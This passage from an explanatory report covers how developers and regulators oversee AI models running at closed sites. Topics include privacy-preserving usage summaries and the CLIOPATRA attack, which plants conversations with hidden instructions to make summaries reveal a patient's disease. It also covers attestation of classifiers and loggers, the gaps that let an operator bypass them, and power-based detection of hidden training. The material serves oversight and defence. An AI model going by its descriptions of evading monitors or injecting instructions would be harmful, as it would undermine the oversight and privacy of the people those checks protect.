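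Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large site with the hardware could afford one every day.

Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions related to security, combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and requests for help with CVs. They often missed sexually explicit material in translation requests. A ministry that translates seized documents would want to know about that weakness, and a summary of its own traffic might reveal others.

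For safety investigations, however, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections. These investigations have no minimum group size and no final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. They helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing search-engine spam. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations.

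Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could exploit the minimum group size. They built a local copy of Clio and mixed artificial medical conversations with real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom and wanted to learn the disease. If the minimum was 50, the attacker inserted 49 conversations that resembled the patient's and contained hidden instructions to reveal the disease. The group reached the minimum only if the patient's conversation joined it, and the summary then often named the disease. The attack succeeded in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right. A language model that checked summaries for private information missed major leaks.

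Anthropic questioned whether the attack would work in practice. In August 2026 it began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, and reported that outside testers were "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not cover outsiders who insert conversations and then read the published summaries. Kairouz works at Google, which has developed a rival system, but the experiment supports the criticism. The experiment does not show that anyone has attacked Anthropic's live service. Fewer patients were also vulnerable when the collection was larger.

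A ministry has less traffic than Claude's public service, so the volume of traffic would protect it less. An outsider has no account there but can send letters, which staff may give to the model. The attacker would also need to see the summaries, which is a good reason for the developer not to publish them.

Google's *Urania* (2025) summarizes conversations and applies differential privacy to the whole process. It adds random noise when grouping conversations and writes each summary from keywords that several conversations share, so a detail that appears in only one conversation should not reach the summary. The protection therefore does not depend on a language model detecting private information.

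The largest published use so far is a study of image generation. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026, containing more than 5.2 million prompts. They dropped groups with fewer than 50 conversations, leaving about 830. The total ε for everything they published was at most 0.04, a very strict limit, with one conversation as the protected record. They could still report, for example, that nearly 80% of conversations about social-media images involved people. They found the noise too great for precise statements about finer comparisons, such as the length of prompts in different categories.

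The study shows that strong privacy can still allow useful results when the questions are broad and the data covers millions of conversations. It did not look for misuse, and it left out conversations that did not clearly fit its categories, which an investigator might want to examine first. If the ministry used the simple Laplace method at ε = 0.04 for its weekly count of 12, the added noise would have a standard deviation of about 35.

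### One-way transfer

An air-gapped site also needs a physical way to send its report. A person can carry a printed page or a disk out of the building, which is slow but makes the report easy to inspect. For regular reports, the site can use a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side, with no path back.

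The site would first write the record in a fixed format with no free-text field. A separate program that the model's administrators do not control would reject any record with an unexpected value or length, and an officer would approve the rest. The diode would then send the file to a computer outside, which would forward it to the developer. Because the receiver cannot confirm delivery or request a missing file, the sender would number the files in sequence and send each one several times. If files 41 and 43 arrived without 42, the developer would know one was missing and could telephone the ministry.

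Organisations with classified networks often point diodes inwards, so that they can import files without letting secrets out. A diode that points outwards stops commands and malware from arriving through that link, but it will transmit a secret file as readily as a harmless count, so only the format check and the officer protect secrecy.

Classifier updates still need a separate route in, such as the portable drive used to bring in new versions of the model. The developer also cannot reply to a report through the diode, so if it recognises a dangerous pattern, it has to contact someone at the ministry who is authorised to act.

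### A separate channel for single cases

The developer can use weekly counts and usage summaries to see that alarms doubled after an update or that staff have started using the model for a new purpose, but not to detect a single incident, such as an agent breaking into another ministry's network. Statistics detailed enough to reveal such an incident would no longer provide the privacy that made them acceptable to the ministry.

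A serious single event therefore needs its own channel, exempt from the minimum group size and the noise. The ministry can use an incident code to report the event without quoting the prompt. The ministry and the developer should agree in advance which categories and severities trigger an immediate message, since staff will otherwise argue about secrecy during the event. Legal reporting deadlines may also apply. The code should include a random case number that only the ministry can match to its logs, so that the developer can ask the ministry to preserve the right records.

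The developer still learns that something happened at a particular site at a particular time. An intelligence agency may consider even that too much to disclose, and could send the code through a national authority that removes the site's name. For most ministries, one 20-bit record about a confirmed break-in discloses far less than the redacted prompt would.

The ministry should also send a test record through this channel every month. Serious events may be years apart, and without tests the developer cannot tell whether the site has had no serious events or the channel has stopped working.

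## Proving which model and which safeguards are running

In remote attestation, the server's chips sign a statement about the software loaded on them, so the developer need not rely entirely on the ministry's word about the model's version and its classifier. The developer can also deliver the weights encrypted and send the key only to a server whose signed statement shows software it has approved.

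The technique relies on confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed area of a computer. The hardware isolates this area and can produce evidence of what is running in it. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and an administrator can then usually copy it from memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that even the operating system cannot read the sealed area's memory and that debugging tools do not work inside it. The ministry could therefore run the model on its own servers without being able to read the weights, and the developer could protect its weights without seeing the ministry's prompts.

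### From the chip's key to the model's key

Suppose the ministry switches on a new server with the encrypted weights already on its disk. The server gets the key in five steps.

1. The chip's manufacturer has already given it a private signing key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that the company fuses this key into its graphics processors (GPUs) at the factory and never exposes it to software. The manufacturer also certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
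2. As the server starts, each layer of software measures the next one, by computing its hash, before starting it. In the example that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, which then measures the system's core. The core can measure the application in turn.
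3. The developer's key service sends the server a new random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurements and a temporary public key that the sealed area has just created. Without the random number, the ministry could send last year's report, from when the classifier was still installed.
4. A verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values expected for approved software.
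5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the sealed area can decrypt it, so nobody who forwards the message can use it.

The hardware combines the measurements in the same way as a tamper-evident log combines its records:

m_i = H(m_(i-1) || H(c_i))

Here c_i is the i-th piece of software and m_i is the measurement after loading it. As in the log, changing one piece changes every later measurement, so loading the correct software afterwards does not restore the expected result.

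Large models run mainly on GPUs, so sealing only the main processor would leave the weights exposed. In current servers, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP seals a whole virtual machine on the processor, while NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs have their own sealed mode. The processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. On NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems, the encryption also covers the links between up to eight GPUs.

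The key service needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU. Intel describes a setup in which its own verifier checks the processor and NVIDIA's independently checks the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the GPU's results include its driver and firmware versions and whether its measurements match the expected ones. These results identify the GPU's own software, so evidence about the language model or the classifier has to come from the virtual machine. *EnclaveX* (2026), a research system, adds a module to the virtual machine's operating system that measures each machine-learning application. A separate service gives the application its keys only after checking that measurement.

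### Three uses at the ministry

The developer can use attestation to confirm the model's version, but measuring the software is not enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general loading program that works with many models, so the program's hash does not identify the model. The developer can solve this by encrypting each version with a different key, so that a server that receives the key for version 7 can open only version 7. If the developer stops issuing the key for version 6, a server that restarts can no longer load that version.

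A regulator who wants to know which model ranked the asylum claims needs more evidence, because the ministry could use the same loader for another company's model. The loader would have to hash the weights and add the result to the signed report. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) warns that a poor hashing scheme could give two very different models the same value, for example if it hashed the weights too early in loading. The paper also points out that a third party can request and check a report without seeing any user's data, so the regulator would not have to rely on the developer's check.

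Attestation can also confirm that the logger and the classifier are loaded, if the developer includes them in the software that the hardware measures. A logger outside the sealed area could record incoming traffic, but attestation would not cover it. The measurement also needs to cover their settings, because an administrator could leave the classifier installed but set its threshold too high for it ever to raise an alarm. According to Gloria Z, an audit of WhatsApp's sealed AI service by the security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasised omissions from the measurement as a source of weaknesses.

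The third use is to refuse the key when a safeguard is missing. The table shows what would happen if the ministry made various changes and then restarted the server.

| The ministry's change | Result of the check | Key |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything matches | Released |
| Goes back to version 6 of the model | The server requests an old key | Released only if the developer still supports version 6 |
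| Removes the logger or the classifier | The measurement differs | Refused |
| Raises the alarm threshold in a measured settings file | The measurement differs | Refused |
| Raises the threshold in a setting that nobody measures | Everything matches | Released |
| Runs an open-weight model on another server | No check takes place | None needed |

A strict check would also refuse legitimate changes. Every classifier update alters the measurement, so the developer has to approve the new value before the ministry installs the update. A chemical-safety agency that tunes the classifier's threshold to its own work would fail a check that requires an exact match. Birkholz and colleagues allow for rules that accept a range or a list of values, so the developer could require an exact match for the software but accept any threshold between two limits.

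The ministry also needs assurance, because the sealed program reads its case files and its administrators cannot look inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties audit the source code and using a build process that always produces an identical program from the same code. The ministry can then build the program itself and compare the result with the developer's copy. If only the developer builds it, the ministry cannot rule out a hidden function.

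In NVIDIA's reference design for running proprietary models on customers' premises, the developer controls the weights and the customer decides what operational data to log or retain. A developer that wants to make logging compulsory would therefore need the customer's agreement and would have to add the logger to the list of approved software.

### Checking a server that has no connection

An air-gapped server cannot contact an outside verifier. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that checks a GPU on the customer's premises but still uses NVIDIA's online services to get the expected measurements and check for revoked certificates. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product for isolated sites that stores copies of this information locally. For AMD processors, Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*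 explains how staff can download the necessary certificates on a connected machine and carry them in. The checking software keeps its own list of revoked certificates.

These copies go out of date. If a manufacturer discovers a serious flaw in its firmware in March and the ministry imports new reference data in June, a vulnerable server will pass every check in between.

The ministry must also decide where to keep the key service. If it stays at the developer's offices, a courier must carry the random number in, the signed report out and the encrypted key back in. The temporary key may exist only in the server's memory, so a power cut during the journey could mean starting again. Alternatively, the developer can install a key service in the ministry. Fortanix (2025) announced an on-premises product in which a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, controls their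 release. A local service lets a server restart within minutes, but the developer must then trust a device in a building it cannot enter.

A signed report contains no prompts, but it can still reveal details about the site that help an attacker. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who learns that a system's firmware is outdated could use this to plan an attack. They also separate the detailed evidence from the verifier's conclusion, which can be much shorter. So a national cybersecurity agency could examine the full report and send the developer only a signed "pass" or "fail".

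### Keys that expire

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. A server that ran for a year without restarting could therefore keep using a model the developer had withdrawn months earlier. To prevent this, the developer can program the sealed software to erase the key and the decrypted weights after a fixed period unless a renewal arrives. Each renewal requires a new attestation report, which the developer can also use to check which version the ministry is running.

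Measuring time is difficult on a machine that somebody else controls. According to Birkholz and colleagues, many sealed environments have no trustworthy clock of their own, and the operator could set an outside clock back. The developer could instead send numbered renewals to mark the passing months, but the operator of an air-gapped site controls every delivery and could hide the passage of time by withholding or replaying them. A protected timer that starts when the key arrives is more reliable. Birkholz and colleagues describe one that forces a machine to restart unless it receives recent proof of the machine's good health. They propose it as a defence against malware, but it could also enforce an expiry date, because the restarted server would need a new key.

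A short expiry limits how long a withdrawn version can keep running, but it requires more frequent renewals, and a late renewal can stop the service. The table assumes that 1% of renewals arrive late and that the delays are independent.

| Lifetime of the key | Renewals per year | Longest use of a withdrawn version | Chance of at least one stoppage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 7 days | 41% |
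| 30 days | 12 | 30 days | 11% |
| 90 days | 4 | 90 days | 4% |
| 180 days | 2 | 180 days | 2% |

The ministry can reduce the risk by renewing early. If it renews a 90-day key every 30 days, the model stops only if the ministry misses three renewals in a row. This protects against delays such as a lost disk or a sick courier, but not against a developer that refuses to renew the key or a government that forbids the developer to renew it. Many customers bought an isolated system to avoid being cut off by the vendor in this way.

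A workable compromise would be a 90-day key with monthly renewals, plus an emergency key that a national authority holds and can use without the developer's consent. The software would record each use of the emergency key. The developer could no longer stop the model, but if the ministry agreed to export that record, the developer could later learn that the ministry had used an unapproved version. An emergency service or a hospital might reasonably want a key that lasts longer than 90 days, while a developer that considered the model's weights dangerous would want a shorter one. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when someone needs to decrypt the weights.

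### What a valid report does not prove

A valid report shows which software started on which kind of chip, but not how well that software works. A classifier that misses half of all malware requests can still have the expected hash, so its report will pass every month. To judge the classifier's quality, the developer still needs test results and the findings of the ministry's reviewers.

The report also does not prove that all traffic passes through the classifier. The approved program might contain a maintenance interface that bypasses the classifier, which only a review of the code would reveal. Gloria Z describes a wider gap. The operator can start a second virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model or without monitoring, and the first machine's report will not show it. Encrypting the weights partly closes this gap because the second machine cannot obtain the key to the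 developer's model, but that machine can still run any model that needs no key.

Attestation cannot show what people do with the model's output. Once a summary of an asylum file appears on a caseworker's screen, it has left the sealed area, and the caseworker may check it carefully or copy it straight into a decision.

The report may also become misleading after the server starts. If an attacker exploits a bug and alters the running program, the measurements from startup will still match. Gloria Z recommends removing everything the model does not need, such as remote login and tools for installing software, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists flaws in the application among the risks its design does not cover. It also lists loss of service, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

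Once the server writes logs to a disk, they are outside the sealed area, and the ministry can delete or rewrite them. Attestation could help detect some of these changes, but it cannot recover deleted records. If the sealed program signed each day's log digest with a key that the administrators could not read, an administrator who rewrote the log could not produce a valid signature for the new version.

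Everyone who relies on a report also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone able to certify the hardware keys could forge a report. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a European regulator checking an American developer's model would depend on American hardware for its evidence.

Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken some of these protections, and the operator of a closed site has that access. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the protections' designers were mainly concerned with attackers who control the software, such as a cloud company's administrator. A developer can therefore treat a valid report as good evidence that an honest ministry has installed the right software, and the need to produce one as a serious obstacle to an administrator who wants to switch off the logger. The report is much weaker evidence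 when a state owns the building and is determined to cheat.

### Speed and adoption

Confidential computing slows a model down, but published measurements of the slowdown vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput, the amount of text processed per second, on the H100. The loss shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured delays instead and found that users waited about 21% longer with one model and 27–30% longer with another.

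Results for newer chips are better, though they come from companies that sell the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 server with confidential computing on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while standard software lost 30–40%. Model training lost 10–13%.

Most of the avoidable loss came from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Sending each one over an encrypted channel took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulation of a model writing text, each step needed about 181 instructions, and the protection made it take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled each step's instructions into one, the protection made the step only 4% longer. A ministry that needs the output of 100 unprotected GPUs would have to buy 104 with a 3% loss and 143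 with a 30% loss, so the configuration affects the number of GPUs needed far more than the protection itself does.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance on its B300. Its table shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 tests, averaging about 3.9%, and only two tests reached 98%.

Companies began offering such systems for customers' premises in 2025 and 2026. In April 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Google's on-premises Gemini on its Blackwell chips, with confidential computing to protect prompts and fine-tuning data. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which use the technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and Deepgram, which uses it with Fortanix for speech models. These announcements show that developers will put valuable weights on machines they do not control. But the companies sell the technology as protection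 for weights and data, and using it to ensure that a classifier or logger is running would be a further step.

The same technology can reduce what a developer sees. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service in which neither the operator nor the developer can read prompts or answers. Such a service gives the developer no more information about misuse than an air-gapped one, unless the sealed area contains a classifier that sends out alerts.

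Larger models are harder to verify because they need more chips, and every chip needs checking. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, NVIDIA gave a talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of chips and switches as a single system.

### Open-weight models

A developer can impose conditions only while it controls the key needed to decrypt the weights. Open-weight models need no key, so anyone who downloads one can run it on any suitable computer, leave out the classifier and never produce an attestation report. Even if the chips support attestation, no outside party has anything to withhold from a user who leaves it switched off.

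An organisation can still volunteer to be checked. The ministry could run an open-weight model in a sealed area and let a regulator check the hash of the weights and confirm that the logger is present. A government could also require these checks of its own departments or suppliers. Compliance would then depend on inspections and penalties, because a server that failed the check would keep working.

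This also limits how strict the developer of a proprietary model can be. If the ministry finds monthly renewals or compulsory logging too burdensome, it can switch to an open-weight model that translates documents well enough. The developer would then lose even the version reports, and the ministry might run the replacement without a classifier.

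## Counting compute at sites the developer does not run

A server can run an open-weight model without producing an attestation report, but it still needs chips and electricity. Someone who knows how many chips a site has and how much power they draw can estimate how much compute the site could perform, even without permission to read its logs. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that the chips perform, and estimating it this way is called compute accounting.

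A developer might use the estimate to judge how heavily a customer could be using its model. A regulator might want to detect undeclared training or fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A government that licensed the export of the chips might want to know whether they are still where the buyer said they would be, and who is using them. An estimate wrong by a factor of two is still useful for judging the rough size of a site, but an export condition may depend on the exact number of chips.

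### From chips to tokens

Three formulas are enough for a first estimate:

- Capacity = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time
- Operations for training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- Operations for inference ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The peak rate is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations the chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that rate the chip achieves in practice. Inference means running a finished model. Each parameter used to process a token accounts for about one multiplication and one addition, which gives the 2 in the inference formula. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the inference formula counts only the active ones, and the training formula needs the same adjustment. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman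 and Tajdari, 2026) estimates that this takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6. Both formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which becomes considerable in very long documents.

Suppose the ministry has 1,024 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, and uses them to serve a model with 70 billion active parameters.

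- One day at 30% utilisation: 1,024 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.65 × 10^22 operations
- One token: 2 × 70 × 10^9 = 1.4 × 10^11 operations
- Tokens a day at 30% utilisation: about 1.9 × 10^11
- Tokens a day at 5% utilisation: about 3.2 × 10^10

Utilisation varies this much because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory at every step of generating text. A chip serving many users at once can use each read for all of them, but with only a few users its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

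The estimate is more informative when compared with the site's declared use. In the earlier example, 1 million ordinary requests a day at roughly 3,000 tokens each come to 3 billion tokens a day. This site could process about 60 times as many at 30% utilisation and 10 times as many at 5%. The ministry may have bought the spare capacity for peak hours or for agents, whose requests can be 40 times longer, but an inspector would have good reason to ask what it is for.

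### Training thresholds

The table shows how long the site would need for various amounts of training at 30% utilisation if it did nothing else.

| Amount of training | Operations | Time at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 23 minutes |
| One third of 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 30 hours |
| Everything the site can do in a month | 8 × 10^23 | 30 days |
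| One third of the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | 79 days |
| One third of 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 126 days |
| 10^25 | 10^25 | 377 days |
| One third of 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.4 years |

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and applies its strictest model-level duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one third of the original model's training compute.

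The 126 days in the table are not a general limit. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that one third of 10^25 FLOP is a fallback threshold, which applies only if the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. For models without systemic risk, the fallback is one third of 10^23 FLOP. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents both fallbacks as the general rule.

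If a 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, the ministry could fine-tune it for 79 days before passing one third of that figure. If the ministry could neither learn nor estimate the figure, it would pass the fallback limit after 30 hours, so it should ask the developer for it. With a model that took 10^26 operations to train, a site of this size would be unlikely ever to reach the threshold.

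A modifier that passes the threshold generally has to document only its own changes. If the model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that the Commission treats any further training by or on behalf of the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Google could therefore fine-tune its model for the ministry without creating a new one, but the ministry might become a provider if it did the same work itself.

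In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lists a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach to estimating training compute. The capacity formula takes the first approach and the training formula takes the second, so an inspector can compare their results. If the ministry declares that it fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens, the work should have taken the whole site about four hours. If the site's records show three weeks, the ministry would need to explain the difference.

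None of these thresholds would catch a small change. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes less than 2% of a day's capacity and may be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Checking the checksum of the weights is a much better way to detect such a change than counting operations.

### What electricity reveals

If each chip and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, and cooling and other overhead add 30%, the site at full draw uses 1,024 × 1 × 1.3 × 24 ≈ 32,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 32 megawatt-hours (MWh). If the meter shows that amount, the chips were evidently busy all day, but they may have processed 190 billion tokens at 30% utilisation or 32 billion at 5%, because a chip waiting for data from memory can still draw much of its full power. If the site draws about the same power in both cases, the meter reading leaves the number of tokens uncertain by a factor of six.

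Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine the same problem for an operator who is trying to deceive the inspector. In simplified form, their model is:

E = r × C + E_0

The energy a meter records is E = rC + E_0, where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E_0 is the energy used by everything else, such as cooling and idle chips. The inspector knows only E. The operator controls the number format, the numbers being processed and the chip's voltage, all of which affect r. After measuring an NVIDIA A100, Kimpson and colleagues concluded that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much computation an operator could hide. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can also rerun the declared work and measure its energy use.

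A power meter is better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing. In large-scale training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. Inference at a busy site has no such rhythm because requests start and finish at different times. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power data.

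*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm of a training run's power draw even when it speeds up or slows down. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary electricity meter, which typically stores one figure every 15 or 30 minutes, would miss the rhythm.

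A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% false alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at a site that never trains anything. Combining the recordings into one test solves most of this problem, raising only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. But all the data was simulated, and the researchers had no measurements from a real facility to check their model of inference against. The detector also responds to any regular load, including some kinds of batch inference. If the ministry has permission to fine-tune, an alarm does not show whether it has exceeded that permission.

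Measuring power closer to the chip gives more detail about the workload. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single H200 chip 10 million times a second. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in their classifier's training data. However, an inspector would have to install probes inside the servers, which a ministry is less likely to accept than a meter on the incoming cable.

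The chips' own sensors need no installation. Rahman and Tajdari read nine standard NVIDIA measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, with no measurable slowdown and no access to prompts or weights. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other runs, a rate that would flag about 31 of the ministry's 1,024 chips even if none were training, but a large training run would show up as hundreds of chips flagged together. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The results also depend on the operator being unable to switch off or falsify the measurements, which is a large assumption when the operator owns the machines.

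### Checking one source against another

Every available source of evidence depends on someone who could falsify it or who sees only part of the site.

| Evidence | What it reveals | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of chips | Maximum capacity | Supplier holds delivery records; operator holds the list of installed chips | Use, and chips bought elsewhere |
| Power meter | Total energy; training rhythm if it is fast enough | Electricity company or operator | Number of tokens, purpose, small fine-tuning runs |
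| Licence metering | Size of the licensed installation | Vendor, often relying on the customer's figures | Software that needs no licence |
| Accelerator telemetry | How busy each chip is, and probably the type of work | Operator, unless the hardware protects the readings | Content and purpose |
| Cloud billing | Chip-hours or tokens sold to each customer | Cloud company | Work that the company does for itself, and customers who use several clouds |
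| Attested counters | Signed counts of tokens or operations | Developer of the counting software and maker of the chip | Anything that runs outside the measured software |

Licence metering can fail to show how much AI compute a site has. Microsoft charges disconnected customers by processor core, and a server has about the same number of cores whether it holds eight accelerators or none. Cloud billing is more informative, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that cloud companies already keep data covering the main indicators a regulator would need.

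Attested counters would be the best evidence, but they are still mostly a proposal. Kimpson and colleagues write that trustworthy chip telemetry requires tamper-resistant sensors and attested monitoring firmware, which do not exist yet. However, a developer could build a token counter into the sealed software that serves its own model.

Comparing two weak sources can still expose an inconsistency. Suppose the ministry's logs show 32 billion tokens in a day, while the electricity meter shows 32 MWh. The inspector reruns a sample of the declared requests on the ministry's servers and finds they run at 30% utilisation. At that utilisation, the site would process 32 billion tokens in about four hours.

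Idle chips also use power. Kimpson and colleagues measured 63 to 96 watts on an idle A100, which has a rated maximum of 400 watts, so a quarter of full power is a high estimate for an idle chip.

- Four hours of declared work at full draw: 5.3 MWh
- Twenty idle hours at a quarter of full draw: 6.7 MWh
- Expected total: 12 MWh
- Unexplained: 20 MWh

In those 20 hours, the chips could have trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 53 billion tokens. But staff may instead have tested another model, or run the real requests a few at a time, at much lower utilisation than the sample. The logger may also have missed some traffic. The inspector can check whether requests were run a few at a time by looking at how many the servers handled at once, and can look for training in the telemetry.

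A simpler check is to compare the chip inventory with the power meter. If the ministry declares 1,024 chips and the meter shows 48 MWh a day, the site either has about 1,500 chips or uses far more power for cooling than declared. As with logs, the comparison works only if different people control the two sources.

### Export rules and the customers behind the chips

American export law gives the US government an interest in these sites as well. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The proposal was based partly on Executive Order 14110, which also required developers to report runs of more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

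*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a stricter rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

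National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a value of 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also estimates the threshold at about 750 NVIDIA H100 or H200 chips.

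The ministry's 1,024 chips score about 16.4 million. The rule would not affect them while only the ministry used the chips, but the ministry would need a licence if it rented out more than 750 to a Chinese company. The calculation counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the rule by renting 400 chips at each of two connected sites.

The rule limits the capacity a customer can access, not the number of operations it performs. A Chinese company that rented slightly under 750 chips could still perform 10^25 operations in about 17 months at 30% utilisation. But officials can check a capacity limit from an inventory and a list of customers, without metering anything.

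The rule therefore relies on know-your-customer checks, in which a seller identifies its buyers and their owners. The supplier must ask the data centre about its customers. If the centre refuses to answer, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The checks extend beyond the immediate customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a licence is also needed when someone uses the access to train or supply models for restricted companies. A data centre that starts selling this much computing power to such a company years after buying the chips needs a licence too. Centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain one.

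Some countries face further conditions. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, in which case, according to Katten, monthly reports are required. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only pre-approved entities. So a sovereign cloud in the Gulf may keep its data and staff under local law while the American government decides who may receive the chips.

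Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which summarises a Reuters report, describes an unfinished American proposal from March 2026. Buyers of 200,000 chips or more would have had to admit export-control officers to their sites. Some smaller shipments could have avoided a licence if the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and prevented customers from linking them into clusters. The manufacturer would then have known more about some closed sites than the developer of the model running there did.

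The November rule may not survive in its present form. The bureau previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bureau now maintains that its rules have prohibited such sales to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The House has passed the bill. It would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

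### Checking where a chip is

Customer checks are of little use if the chips are no longer at the customer's site. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes smugglers who import chips legally into countries such as Malaysia through shell companies, relabel them and send them to China.

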